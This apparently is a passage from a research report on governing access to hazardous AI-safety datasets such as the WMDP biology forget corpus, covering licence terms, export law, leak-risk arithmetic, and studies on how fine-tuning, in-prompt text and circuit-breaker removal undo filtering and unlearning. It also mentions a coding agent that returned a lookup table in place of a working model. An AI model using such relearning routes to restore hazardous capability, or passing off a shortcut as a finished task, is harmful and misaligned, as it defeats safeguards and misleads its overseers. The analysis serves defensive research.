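A data use agreement fits better, but it doesn't bind a stranger who downloads the file after an approved user leaks it. Copyright could still restrict the stranger, but the owner of a corpus made from other people's papers doesn't hold the copyright in those papers. At most, the owner has rights in the selection, the labels and any original notes.

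It also matters who agrees to the terms. The agreement for SORRY-Bench (2025), a set of about 9,200 unsafe requests for testing whether models refuse, requires anyone who accepts it for an employer to guarantee that they have the authority to do so. A doctoral student who clicks "accept" probably lacks that authority, so a dataset owner who wants to hold a university responsible needs a university official's signature, as NIH requires for its genetic database.

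### Why an open licence undoes a gate

The MIT licence lets anyone with a copy use, change, publish and sell it, provided they keep the copyright notice. If a restricted corpus carried that licence, the first approved applicant could post it publicly without breaking the licence.

Some gated datasets carry licences that allow redistribution. *GuidedBench*, a benchmark for methods of getting round models' safeguards, is gated on Hugging Face but has a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which permits sharing. Creative Commons licences also forbid people who pass a work on from adding legal terms or technical barriers that restrict what the licence allows, a condition that CUHK Library's *Terms of Use* sets out for its own datasets. The gate's conditions might still bind a user as a separate contract, but a user could reasonably rely on the licence instead. *HARC* (2026) lists WildJailbreak,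 a collection of prompts for safety training, under ODC-BY, which also allows redistribution with attribution.

WMDP's MIT licence belongs to the code repository. The README by Li and colleagues links to the questions and corpora without giving a licence for each, and the Center for AI Safety's collection page doesn't give any either. A software licence doesn't necessarily cover research papers stored elsewhere, so anyone who wants to reuse the questions or the retain corpora should check each dataset's own page for a licence. Even if the biology forget corpus had an open licence, that wouldn't clearly cancel the promise that SecureBio's applicants made.

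The simplest fix is to license the code openly, mark the corpus's licence as "other", and state that the agreement prevails if the two conflict. NITRC's *Modified Attribution-NonCommercial-ShareAlike 4.0 (No Resharing)* instead alters a Creative Commons licence so that users may adapt the data but not pass it on. The legal effect is much the same, but people who recognise the name may not read as far as the change.

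### The clauses

The table compares the terms for four restricted datasets. The BioDisclose column covers only its original high-risk prompts and most dangerous answers.

| Term | WMDP biology forget corpus (opening page of the form) | BioDisclose | PhiShark2026 | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No limit stated | Auditing, replication or defensive research; no capability enhancement | Defensive or security research | Research and evaluation, including commercial; no training for harmful purposes |
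| Passing it on | Only to listed collaborators, unless the owner agrees | No | Not to unauthorised third parties | Not to any third party |
| Storage | Nothing stated | The applicant's own handling plan | An isolated environment | Nothing stated |
| Excerpts in publications | Nothing stated | No sensitive content | Nothing stated | Nothing specific |
| Deletion | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | On request, with written confirmation if the owners want it |
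| Ending access | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | In cases of misuse | At any time, for any reason or none |

A purpose clause should name the permitted tasks. "Research only" excludes very little, since someone who restores a model's knowledge of viruses may well be doing research. Zhu and colleagues would require BioDisclose users to promise not to use the material for capability enhancement. In a licence for a forget corpus, that wording would forbid relearning tests, which deliberately restore a dangerous ability. A better clause would allow unlearning, filtering and relearning tests, provided that users don't share the relearned models they make.

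The owner must also decide who else in a laboratory may open the files. SecureBio asks one applicant to list everyone who will have access. Under the Stanford agreement for *INSPECT* (2023), a medical dataset about blood clots in the lungs, each user in an organisation must register and accept the terms individually. Individual registration is more work, but it means that a student who joins halfway through a project has at least seen the rules. If the owner uses a list, they should require the applicant to update it whenever someone joins or leaves.

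Redistribution clauses often don't cover outside services. SORRY-Bench users may not "disclose" the dataset to any third party, yet testing a commercial model means sending the prompts to the company that runs it. The agreement grants a right to evaluate models, so its drafters presumably meant to allow this, but they should have written an exception. The same gap matters more for a forget corpus. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) used Gemini Flash, a Google model, to write questions and answers from the WMDP biology and cybersecurity corpora. The opening page of SecureBio's form doesn't cover outside services, and a careful person could think in good faith that using one isn't distribution.

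Medical data has clearer rules. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) explains that the agreement for its hospital records prohibits sending them to third parties, including through an API. The document also strongly recommends running models locally. The owner of a forget corpus could adopt the same rule and extend it to cloud backups and to AI coding assistants, which may send project files to an outside company without the user noticing.

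For storage, ScanCode LicenseDB's *rexgradient nc* reproduces an agreement for another medical dataset that calls for "appropriate administrative, technical, and physical safeguards". Two people could disagree about whether an office laptop meets that standard. The isolated environment that Çolhak and colleagues require for PhiShark2026 is easier to check. The medical agreement's rule that users may download only the part of the data they need is worth copying.

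Researchers also need to know what they may quote. Taken literally, SORRY-Bench's ban on disclosure would prohibit printing even a single prompt in a paper. A workable clause would let researchers publish scores freely but require them to submit any excerpts to the owner, who would have, say, ten working days to object. The owner should be able to object only to hazardous text, since otherwise they could veto criticism of their own dataset.

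It works better for the licence to set a deletion date than to require deletion on request, because the request may never come. The deletion clause should cover backups, and the owner should keep every version of the corpus so that people can recheck a result after the original researchers have deleted their copies.

SORRY-Bench's owners can end the agreement without giving a reason. This lets them act quickly in an emergency, but a researcher could spend a year on a project and lose the data after finding something embarrassing. A fairer licence would let the owner suspend access immediately if they suspect misuse, but require them to then give reasons and let the researcher appeal.

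None of the terms in the table requires a user to report a leak. An agreement could require users to report one within two days, stating what got out and who might have it. It should also promise that an honest and prompt report won't by itself lead to anyone losing access, because otherwise someone who has lost a laptop may keep quiet. Owners should hesitate to copy *INSPECT*'s requirement that users cover Stanford's losses and legal fees, which a small laboratory may be unable to afford.

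### Derived material

Most people who receive a corpus will make something new from it, and a ban on sharing "the dataset" may not cover what they make. Copyright helps little, because it protects the wording of a text and not the facts in it. Someone could rewrite a magic museum's account of a card trick without keeping any of the original sentences, and readers would still learn the trick.

Text made from a restricted corpus, including summaries, translations, paraphrases and synthetic questions, should therefore stay under the corpus's terms unless the owner clears it. For example, users of *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a set of medical questions built from hospital records on PhysioNet, must complete the same training and sign the same agreement as users of the records. For a forget corpus, this would cover material like O'Brien and colleagues' rewritten WMDP papers. The rule is stricter than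 necessary for some synthetic questions, which may reveal no more than the public WMDP questions do, so the owner needs a quick way to clear them.

Classifiers and numerical data are harder to handle because they can be hazardous without containing a recognisable passage. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) automatically check that the data released with *BioFirewall*, a tool that screens plans for editing genomes, contains only vectors (lists of numbers), scores and gene symbols, with no biological sequences. They used two restrictively licensed cancer-gene databases only on their own machines and published only aggregate results from them. This is a good model for statistics but is less reliable for vectors computed from text, since someone may be able to recover part of a passage from them.

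The terms should let researchers publish models that have unlearned hazardous knowledge but not models that have relearned it, as a secure facility would. They should also cover adapters, which are small files of weight changes that anyone can apply to a public model. A researcher who shared an adapter trained on the corpus would be sharing the restored ability, even if the relearned model stayed private.

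An owner could set all this out in a few sentences:

> These terms apply to any text that a person or program makes from the corpus, including paraphrases, summaries, questions and answers, unless we clear it for release. You may publish scores and statistics. You may publish a model that has unlearned the corpus if you first test it on questions we agree in advance. You may not share a classifier, adapter or other model trained on the corpus without our written permission. If this agreement ends, you may leave published unlearned models in place but must delete everything else.

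The draft's final sentence addresses an uncertainty in SORRY-Bench's terms. When that agreement ends, users must destroy the dataset "and related materials", and they can't easily tell whether a model counts. The required test is the weakest part of the draft, because a model can fail the agreed questions and still relearn the subject from a little text. An owner could also ask for a relearning test, but every project would then need more computing. Some existing licences already treat data and models separately. For example, the Allen Institute for AI's *ImpACT License High Risk* defines data, models and data derivatives individually, so a different rule can be set for each.

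Derived material also inherits obligations from the sources behind it. SORRY-Bench contains rewritten items from ten earlier collections, including HEx-PHI, the set of harmful instructions released with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Someone who builds on SORRY-Bench may need to read the terms of all ten.

### Journal articles that belong to other people

PubMed, the index behind WMDP's biology corpora, is free to search, but the copyright in the articles it lists usually belongs to their authors or publishers. US law reserves copying and distribution to the copyright holder, with an exception for fair use. To decide whether a use is fair, courts weigh its purpose, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. Non-profit safety research is a purpose that favours fair use, while copying whole articles weighs against it.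 Limiting the corpus to a few dozen researchers probably reduces any effect on the market, but doesn't settle whether the copying is fair use.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* that nobody can judge a dataset's legal risk from its licence terms alone, and that people must trace how its contents have been redistributed. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) shows a fairly honest way to handle mixed rights. Its creators put their own labels and code under the MIT licence and left each prompt under its source's licence. Two of the four sources had no explicit licence, so they included those prompts as fair use and promised to remove any within 30 days of a request. They also planned to give the maintainers of all four sources 14 days to review the release. But removal affects only the central copy, so the owner of a restricted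 corpus also needs the right to make recipients delete individual documents. SORRY-Bench's agreement lets its owners demand deletion "in whole or in part".

Using openly licensed text avoids the copying problem. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) built a harmless biology dataset from Wikipedia and released it under Wikipedia's own Creative Commons licence. This works well for a public dataset, but is harder to do with a restricted one. Many open-access papers carry Creative Commons licences, and an owner who hands out copies under a no-sharing agreement may be adding a restriction those licences forbid. The agreement could arguably cover only the owner's selection and labels, but then it wouldn't stop anyone from sharing the papers.

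One way round both problems is to distribute a list of papers and a program that fetches them, so that each researcher gets the text from its publisher. The list is the owner's own work, so the owner can keep it under a data use agreement. It needs one because an attacker could use it as a reading list. However, researchers without subscriptions would get an incomplete corpus, and their results might not be comparable with anyone else's.

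### US export rules

The Export Administration Regulations exempt unclassified information that is "published". Information counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and posting it on an open website is enough. A file shared only with approved people who promise not to pass it on doesn't count as published.

An owner who restricts distribution can therefore lose the exemption, at least for new material. Methods, expert annotations and answer keys that have only ever gone to approved users have not been published in this sense. Articles that are already public presumably remain published even if someone also restricts access to copies of them. The status of the collection itself is uncertain, because the definition concerns information and doesn't address whether an expert selection of public papers is new information.

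A separate exemption covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It applies only if the researchers are free to publish and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A team that chooses to withhold its own corpus may still be free to publish it, so the exemption might survive, but a ban imposed by a sponsor would be more of a problem. If recipients accept a clause that lets the owner block publication, their university's export office may conclude that their project no longer qualifies.

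Without an exemption, sharing may still be legal, but the owner has to work out whether the rules control the information and whether sharing it with a particular recipient requires a government licence. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, so even sharing within one laboratory may require a licence. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military technology, have their own, differently worded exemption for public-domain information. Lawyers checked WMDP's public questions against both sets of rules, but that does not settle the legal status of a privately shared corpus. An owner who is still unsure after taking legal advice can ask the Commerce Department for an advisory opinion. Publishing a hazardous corpus just to qualify for an exemption would be a poor solution.

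### After a breach

The terms in the table give owners few remedies. Çolhak and colleagues can revoke access, and SORRY-Bench's owners can also demand deletion, but neither set of terms includes a further penalty. Owners can use these remedies only if they notice a breach. Hugging Face counted 1,129 downloads of SORRY-Bench in one month, and even if many were repeats, no small team could follow up on them all.

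Written terms can do little once a dataset's files are in circulation, as face-recognition datasets show. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that 69% of the images in MegaFace had licences forbidding commercial use, but companies obtained the dataset anyway. After the creators of MS-Celeb-1M took it down, people kept downloading it from a file-sharing site, and datasets derived from it remained openly available.

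A forget corpus could be even harder to remove from a website. Under US law, a copyright takedown notice must come from the rights holder or their agent. The corpus's owner could send one for its own labels or notes, but for the papers it would have to persuade the publishers to act or rely on the website's rules about dangerous content.

NIH can enforce its terms more easily than a small team can, because universities sign its agreements and want to keep their access to its data. NIH has recorded violations and has had approved users destroy a withdrawn dataset. If a recipient breaks the terms, a small team can still write to the recipient's institution, refuse future requests and tell other dataset owners.

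Users also need to be able to read the terms before they can follow them. In June 2024, a user had to accept AI2's responsible-use guidelines to open one of its models, but the link to them was broken. Mihaiii asked for the right address in *The link to the AI2 responsible user guidelines is broken*, and a project member supplied it. Anyone who accepted before then had agreed to rules they couldn't read, and would have a decent excuse for breaking one. An owner can avoid this by putting the full terms on the request page and emailing each recipient a dated copy.

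## How much misuse the restrictions prevent

Vetting and licences affect only people who apply. Whether they prevent misuse depends on what refused applicants do next and what happens to the copies approved applicants receive.

A restriction stops a particular person from misusing a forget corpus only if the owner refuses them or the access process deters them from applying, they find no adequate substitute, and they can't get a leaked copy. If any of these conditions fails, the restriction still takes up honest researchers' time but doesn't stop that person.

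### Refusals and substitutes

Let r be the chance that the owner refuses someone with bad intent, and s the chance that a refused person finds an equivalent source. Leaving leaks aside for now,

share of attempts stopped = r(1 − s)

Suppose r is 0.8, as for the reviewer in the invented vetting example, and s is 0.9. The restriction then stops 8% of attempts (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). All the values in these formulas are illustrative, since nobody has published measurements of r or s for a forget corpus.

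| Chance of refusal (r) | Substitute likely (s = 0.9) | Even odds (s = 0.5) | Substitute unlikely (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 40% | 72% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

When close substitutes exist, even a perfect check stops only 10% of attempts, so the owner gains very little from adding a video call to the application process. The owner also can't do much to lower s, because it depends mostly on what other people have published.

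The formula understates the benefit of restrictions in one respect. It counts a person as not stopped even if they need six months to assemble what the corpus would have given them in an afternoon, although some people would give up during those six months and others might attract attention.

### Leaks

If n recipients each have a chance p of leaking the file, and their leaks are independent of one another, then

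chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 300 recipients has a 0.5% chance of letting the file leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. An owner could approve 300 careful people, each of whom would almost certainly keep the file safe, and still expect to lose control of it.

| Recipients (n) | Each has a 0.1% chance of leaking | Each has a 0.5% chance of leaking |
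|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 14% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 300 | 26% | 78% |

The closest real figure for the leak probability p is NIH's 0.1% rate of known violations, which isn't specific to leaks. The number of recipients, n, is also uncertain. Hugging Face lists 565 downloads of the WMDP biology papers, but the number of recipients may differ because one person may download the file several times and a whole laboratory may share one download.

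Independence is a strong assumption because recipients at the same university may share a server, so their leaks would tend to happen together. For a given p, that makes the chance of at least one leak lower than the formula gives. But the formula also leaves out theft from the host, which could expose the file however careful the recipients were.

In the worst case, a single leak puts the file within reach of everyone who wants it. The three conditions then multiply:

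share of attempts stopped = r(1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ

With the values above, this is 0.08 × 0.22, or a little under 2%. The true figure should be higher, since a leaked copy may go unnoticed and the restriction works normally until the leak. But n only grows, so a restriction on a popular dataset gets weaker each year even if the owner keeps the same standards.

### The argument that attackers lack the data

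All this suggests that the restriction on WMDP's biology papers could be nearly useless unless s is much lower than 0.9. The best argument that s is lower comes from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP biology papers. The attacks ran for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the model's weights) and used about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models' scores on the WMDP questions rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. The test was demanding because the questions came from the same papers, so the fine-tuning text contained many of the answers.

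*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* interprets the experiment less favourably. It estimates that recovering the lost performance takes roughly 10,000 steps, and that such a run costs about $50 in rented computing for someone who already has suitable text. The two papers disagree about how much knowledge came back, but both consider the computing cheap. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a very large amount, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

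The case for the restrictions therefore depends on how much the text would cost an attacker. Li and colleagues reported spending over $200,000 on WMDP's datasets and evaluations, and O'Brien and colleagues infer that good fine-tuning data might require tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. If so, the text would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing, and releasing the corpus would remove the attacker's largest expense.

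The argument is reasonable, but the $200,000 figure gives it less support than it seems to. The figure includes exam questions and evaluations across three fields, which an attacker doesn't need, and an attacker doesn't have to match the quality of a research dataset. The papers are public, so the expense lies in choosing them, and that has become cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues used an open-weight model to label about 75,000 web pages for their filter. They could check its labels against WMDP's expert selection, but someone without the corpus would find it harder to tell whether a model had chosen well.

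The WMDP papers, which experts selected, restored more knowledge than an equal amount of the text that the filter had removed, but they had an unfair advantage because the test questions came from them. The removed text may have taught the models hazardous things that the test didn't cover. The WMDP papers are therefore better preparation for the WMDP test, but it is unclear whether they would be much more useful to an attacker.

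### When an attacker doesn't need the corpus

The forget corpus matters much less when an attacker can break a model's safeguard without it. O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its activations become scrambled when it processes text on a hazardous subject. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid this safeguard, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions didn't change. For a model protected only by circuit breaking, s is close to 1 whatever the corpus owner does, because an attacker can use Wikipedia articles instead.

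Filtered models can still use hazardous text that someone puts in the prompt. To test this, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from abstracts in the forget corpus. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who could see the abstract. Filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

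These questions tested only whether a filtered model could find an answer in a short passage, not whether it could combine dozens of papers into a workable plan. The result still weakens one part of the case for restricting the corpus, because someone with a single question needs only one relevant paper and can get public papers individually. The corpus mainly helps people who want to change what a model knows across a whole subject, or who don't know which paper they need.

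An attacker may also be able to avoid this work by using a capable model whose developer never filtered its training data. Restoring a filtered model is worthwhile only if the result is better than the unfiltered models available. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than other public models of the time, so an attacker could get a more dangerous model without the forget corpus. If the developers of the strongest open-weight models came to rely on filtering, text that could undo it would become much more useful to attackers.

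### Evidence from protein models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its research partners tested the same safeguard in the protein-model experiment. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says the results, published in October 2026, show that filtering is selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

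Filtering mainly reduced performance on viral proteins. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters and tested how well each one predicted the effects of mutations. Larger models did better. But with the same increase in size, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, and 99% as much on everything else. Filtering therefore had more effect on the larger models, which are the ones people worry about.

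Larger models also cost more to restore. On one measure, recovery took three to six times as much computing for the 3-billion-parameter model as for a 650-million-parameter one. Recovery cost less than $80 at the sizes tested, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* suggests that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

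When the researchers removed data on only some families of viruses from training, the models mostly got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the rest. A model evidently has to see data on a family to do well on it, so withholding that data can limit what the model can do. The paper draws the same conclusion and says that developers may need to control access either to models or to the data that would restore the lost abilities.

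The other result is less favourable. The team trained a filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, none of which the filter would have removed. This closed 63% of the gap in predicting viral mutations on one set of tests and 33% on another. Unfiltered models given the same extra training stayed ahead, so the harmless data was only a partial substitute. Even so, an owner can't assume s is zero just because every copy of the sensitive data is secured.

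The study's costs exclude finding and selecting the data, which is fair for protein sequences because most are public. The study therefore tests the case where s is close to 1. It shows that a filter is a weak safeguard in that case, but provides little evidence about text that is hard to obtain. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind and used one family of designs, so the exact percentages may not generalize. They withheld their models, filtered data and fine-tuning code, which suggests they expect restrictions to do at least some good.

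### O'Brien's reassessment and coding agents

In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, co-lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, wrote that the paper had been too favourable to filtering. He still thinks filtering is useful for preventing a model from learning a subject. But he worries that companies treat it as a robust protection for open-weight models, when attackers can fine-tune those models on the missing material or put it in the prompt. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

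In 2025 he reasoned that a model that needs the hazardous text in its prompt adds little, because a person with the same text could read it. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks this was true of that summer's chatbots but not of later AI systems. For example, he already knows how to write code, yet he gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock.

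This is a change of judgement rather than a new experiment, since the paper had already reported that filtered models use text in the prompt. The coding example also comes from a field where agents are unusually good. But if agents can do more with a given text, the same leaked corpus becomes more dangerous.

AI coding agents may also make restrictions easier to get round. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four of them to rebuild three biological design tools. Each agent had 12 hours on a single graphics processor, no internet access, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper that introduced the tool. All four roughly matched the score of a molecule-design tool whose code has never been released, even when they had only the abstract. The best agent also beat the published score of a well-known tool for designing protein sequences. None clearly reproduced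 the most complex tool, and one returned a lookup table of known structures instead of a working model. Attempts cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

Some of the agents may have remembered public code from their training, and each tool was scored on one narrow task, but the results suggest that withholding the code for simpler tools now gives little protection. They don't show the same for data, because Muthupandiyan and colleagues gave every agent the training data. If skill and code are becoming easier to get, data may be the main thing an attacker still lacks, as O'Brien and colleagues argued. But agents that can build a tool in 12 hours can presumably also read and sort papers, and if they do that well, s will rise. The protection from restricting a corpus made from public papers will therefore probably shrink as agents improve, though nobody can say how fast.

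### Casual and determined users

A single value for s hides large differences between people. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when the data is public and a model's weights are open, filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them outright. Restricting access to a corpus of public papers probably has the same effect, and deterrence works best on people who are making little effort.

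Suppose 100 people would misuse a corpus if they had it. Ninety are casual misusers who would download an open file out of curiosity or spite but put little effort into finding another. The other ten are determined and have time, money and some training. These figures are also invented, and they do not account for leaks.

| Group | People | Chance of refusal (r) | Chance of a substitute (s) | Number stopped |
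|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 90 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 57 |
| Determined | 10 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

The restriction stops 57% of all attempts, but probably none by the determined group. Its benefit therefore depends on how much harm the casual group could do with the file. Turning text about pathogens into a weapon takes equipment, materials and practical skill, so most casual users would not come close to making one. Misusing a cyber corpus takes less additional work, so stopping casual users may prevent more harm there, even though WMDP's owners worried more about biology.

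Some casual misusers may soon be able to do what only determined ones could do before. Language models already help people with limited training match experts on some biology tasks, and an agent that can carry out a long project makes persistence less important. Restricting access might then prevent more harm, unless the same agents also find these users a substitute for the restricted data. It's hard to say which effect will be larger.

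The restriction may also hinder some determined users, an effect the table doesn't include. Applying for access leaves a record, and a determined person who wants to avoid one has to pay to gather the material some other way. An expense of tens of thousands of dollars could be enough to stop a lone attacker with modest savings, though it would be negligible for a government weapons programme.

### Proxy text and truly sensitive text

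Nearly all of this evidence concerns proxies such as the WMDP papers. Their contents are public, so s is high and the harm from a leak is limited.

Suppose a laboratory compiles truly sensitive text, such as unpublished notes on a dangerous method. No library holds a substitute, so s might be 0.1 or less, and with r at 0.8 a gate would stop at least 72% of attempts before counting leaks. But the damage from a leak would be far worse than from a leak of published text, and 300 recipients would be much too many. These numbers support the magic museum's decision to give nobody a copy of its 100 unpublished passages, while its approval process for passages from ordinary books can achieve only a modest delay.

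O'Brien and colleagues expect a genuinely hazardous dataset to be much harder to build than WMDP, because it needs rarer expertise. That would strengthen the case for guarding such a dataset, and it means results on proxies may understate how much restricting truly sensitive data could achieve. Researchers can't easily check this, because they would have to create the dangerous dataset and then train models on it.

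Restricting such data achieves far less once it has been openly available online. Axios noted in its coverage of the pathogen data proposal that released data can't be recalled, and that other people can fine-tune a filtered model on whatever remains online. Jassi Pannu answered in the same article that people keep failing to predict what AI will be able to do, so it is worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes even without knowing when they might arrive. This is a good argument for deciding on access before the first release, but a much weaker one for restricting a corpus of papers that have been in libraries for years.

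### What no study has measured

There is no published estimate of how many people have tried to misuse a forget corpus, or of how many the restrictions have stopped. An absence of known incidents would not show that the restrictions work, because there would also be no incidents if nobody dangerous had ever applied for access.

Existing experiments measure how well a model answers multiple-choice questions or predicts the effects of mutations, which is several steps away from measuring harm. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* states that no benchmark yet connects its scores to biological risk for models of this kind. This gap is common in the field. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviewed how far biosecurity evaluations of AI models are from estimating real-world risk. A restriction that keeps a model's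 score at 25% instead of 40% has prevented something, but nobody can convert the difference into a number of attacks.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the effort put into a corpus and the harm it could do is also unknown. Researchers could study part of this safely by filtering a harmless subject, such as medieval law, out of a model's training data. They could then pay several teams to build corpora on that subject with budgets of $100, $1,000 and $10,000. One team might consist only of AI agents. Fine-tuning copies of the filtered model on each corpus would show how much more knowledge a larger budget restores. If the $100 corpus restored nearly as much as the most expensive one, the cost argument for restricting collections of public text would be much weaker.

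The other quantities can be measured too. An owner could let an outside group submit fake applications and count how many are approved, which would give a rough value for r. Owners could begin to estimate p by marking each copy individually and tracing leaks, though this would take several years and many datasets. They could share these counts without revealing anything about what their datasets contain.

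## What restriction costs research and how to keep results checkable

The harm a restriction does to research is nearly as hard to measure as its benefits, because projects that never start produce no papers. Papers that use WMDP give some indirect evidence. Researchers who can't get a forget corpus have to use something else, so if restriction were distorting the field, substitutes should appear in their methods. They do, but restriction is probably not the main reason.

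### What papers mean by "WMDP data"

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) used the real corpora to test a method that finds and suppresses the internal features a model uses for a hazardous subject. They took 5,000 random entries from the biology forget corpus, about a fifth of it, and all 986 from the cybersecurity corpus, then cut every text to its first 1,000 characters. They call the biology documents abstracts, although Li and colleagues collected papers. The difference may hardly matter at this length, since a paper usually opens with its abstract.

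In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write and paraphrase question-and-answer pairs based on the WMDP biology questions. They trained on these pairs and on items from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, then tested the result on the same biology questions. Li and colleagues had kept their questions out of unlearning to avoid this overlap.

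*Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WMDP's harmful content as the benchmark questions themselves and its retain set as MMLU, a general exam collection. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, describes the benchmark in much the same way. Either the teams trained models on the questions they later tested them with, or they trained on the corpora and described them wrongly. If they did use MMLU as retain data, their MMLU scores also come from an exam the models had trained on.

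The two papers also show that scores can differ widely even when the data has the same name. Both applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, which started at 64.6% on the WMDP biology questions and 58.5% on MMLU. Afterwards the biology scores were close, at 24.8% in the 2025 paper and 25.6% in the 2026 paper, but MMLU fell to 31.9% in the first and only to 49.4% in the second. The 2025 comparison left out the retain term, which amounts to setting α to zero in the unlearning loss, while the 2026 comparison included it and searched more settings. The 2025 result alone would suggest that RMU severely damages a model's general performance.

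Changing the forget text can matter even more. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the team behind BioDisclose) ran RMU on a Mistral model with two cybersecurity forget sets, searching the same range of settings for each. The model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 50.2% to 48.2% with WMDP's corpus, and to 4.5% with write-ups from hacking competitions. A researcher who used the write-ups because WMDP's corpus was unavailable could publish a very misleading result about RMU.

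The retain text matters too, and some methods make its influence explicit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, collect a model's activations on retain text in a matrix H_R and look for directions in which those activations are close to zero. A second matrix, N, keeps only the part of a proposed change that lies in these directions. If E is the change that remains and H_F holds the activations on forget text, then

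E·H_F = E·N·H_F

The model can therefore forget only through directions that the retain text barely uses. If N·H_F is zero, this kind of change can't affect the forget text. Two teams with the same forget corpus but different retain texts would each get a different N, and so different limits on what they could remove.

Nothing in these descriptions points to a refused request. Ashuach and colleagues evidently had the corpora, and Yan and colleagues wanted data in the form of conversations, which the papers in the corpus don't provide. Wang and colleagues do mention access as one reason why researchers often can't obtain complete retain data. But they mean all of a model's original training data apart from the part to be forgotten, which is a much larger problem than a gated corpus. Careless description explains much of the confusion, and a paper can fix that in a few sentences whether or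 not its data is restricted. For example:

> We ran unlearning on 5,000 documents drawn at random (seed 42) from version 1.2 of the biology forget corpus, each cut to 1,000 characters. We used Wikipedia text as the retain corpus. We chose settings on half of the WMDP biology questions and report accuracy on the other half.

Papers often don't make clear whether they used separate questions for choosing settings and for reporting results. Ashuach and colleagues did split the questions this way. Zhu and colleagues chose the best three settings for each method using scores on the same WMDP questions they reported, which makes every result look a little better than it should.

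### What download counts can't show

Download counts look like more direct evidence. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety's collection on Hugging Face listed these figures:

| Item | Downloads | Open to everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | About 25,700 | Yes |
| Retain corpora | About 1,900 | Yes |
| Biology forget corpus | 565 | Depends on the repository's settings |
| Cybersecurity forget corpus | 192 | Depends on the repository's settings |
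| Economics, law and physics corpora | 179 | Yes |
| Unlearned Zephyr-7B | 201 | Yes |

People downloaded the questions about 45 times for every download of the biology forget corpus, which requires an application. This ratio doesn't show how many researchers the restriction kept out, because the gap is even wider for corpora that require no application. People downloaded the questions about 144 times for every download of the economics, law and physics corpora.

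Most of the gap probably reflects different uses. Anyone scoring a model needs the questions, and testing software may fetch them again for each new machine. Only people changing a model need the corpora, and a laboratory can download a corpus once and keep it on a shared drive for years. The collection doesn't give the period the counts cover, so they can't show whether access became easier or harder after the repositories changed in May 2025.

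A dataset owner could measure exclusion much better by tracking and publishing how many people opened the request form, finished it and got the data, and how long they waited. People who gave up halfway are the hardest to learn about, so it would help to ask for an email address on the form's first page and write to them later, since a few would answer.

### Delay and refusal

Delay is usually the first problem. The months-long waits for NIH's genetic database show what can happen when several offices have to approve a request. SecureBio promised a much faster response on its form. A week's wait hardly affects a three-year doctorate, but it can prevent a researcher from answering a reviewer or checking a surprising claim while people are still discussing it.

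Delays get worse when a project needs several restricted datasets. If each owner has a chance q of answering in time, and the owners act independently, then

chance of having all k datasets in time = qᵏ

Yan and colleagues combined material from three sources. If all three had required approval and each owner had an independent 80% chance of answering within a month, the team would have had only about a 50% chance of getting everything by then (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). These figures are invented, but each additional approval does make delay more likely, so owners should consider accepting one another's approvals.

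Applicants who are refused access lose a project, and vetting tends to disadvantage people without an institution. Restriction can also leave errors in the data uncorrected. Outsiders could find the longest-answer shortcut in WMDP's biology questions only because the questions were public. The forget corpora may have similar flaws, such as duplicated papers or a topic the experts missed, but far fewer people can look for them.

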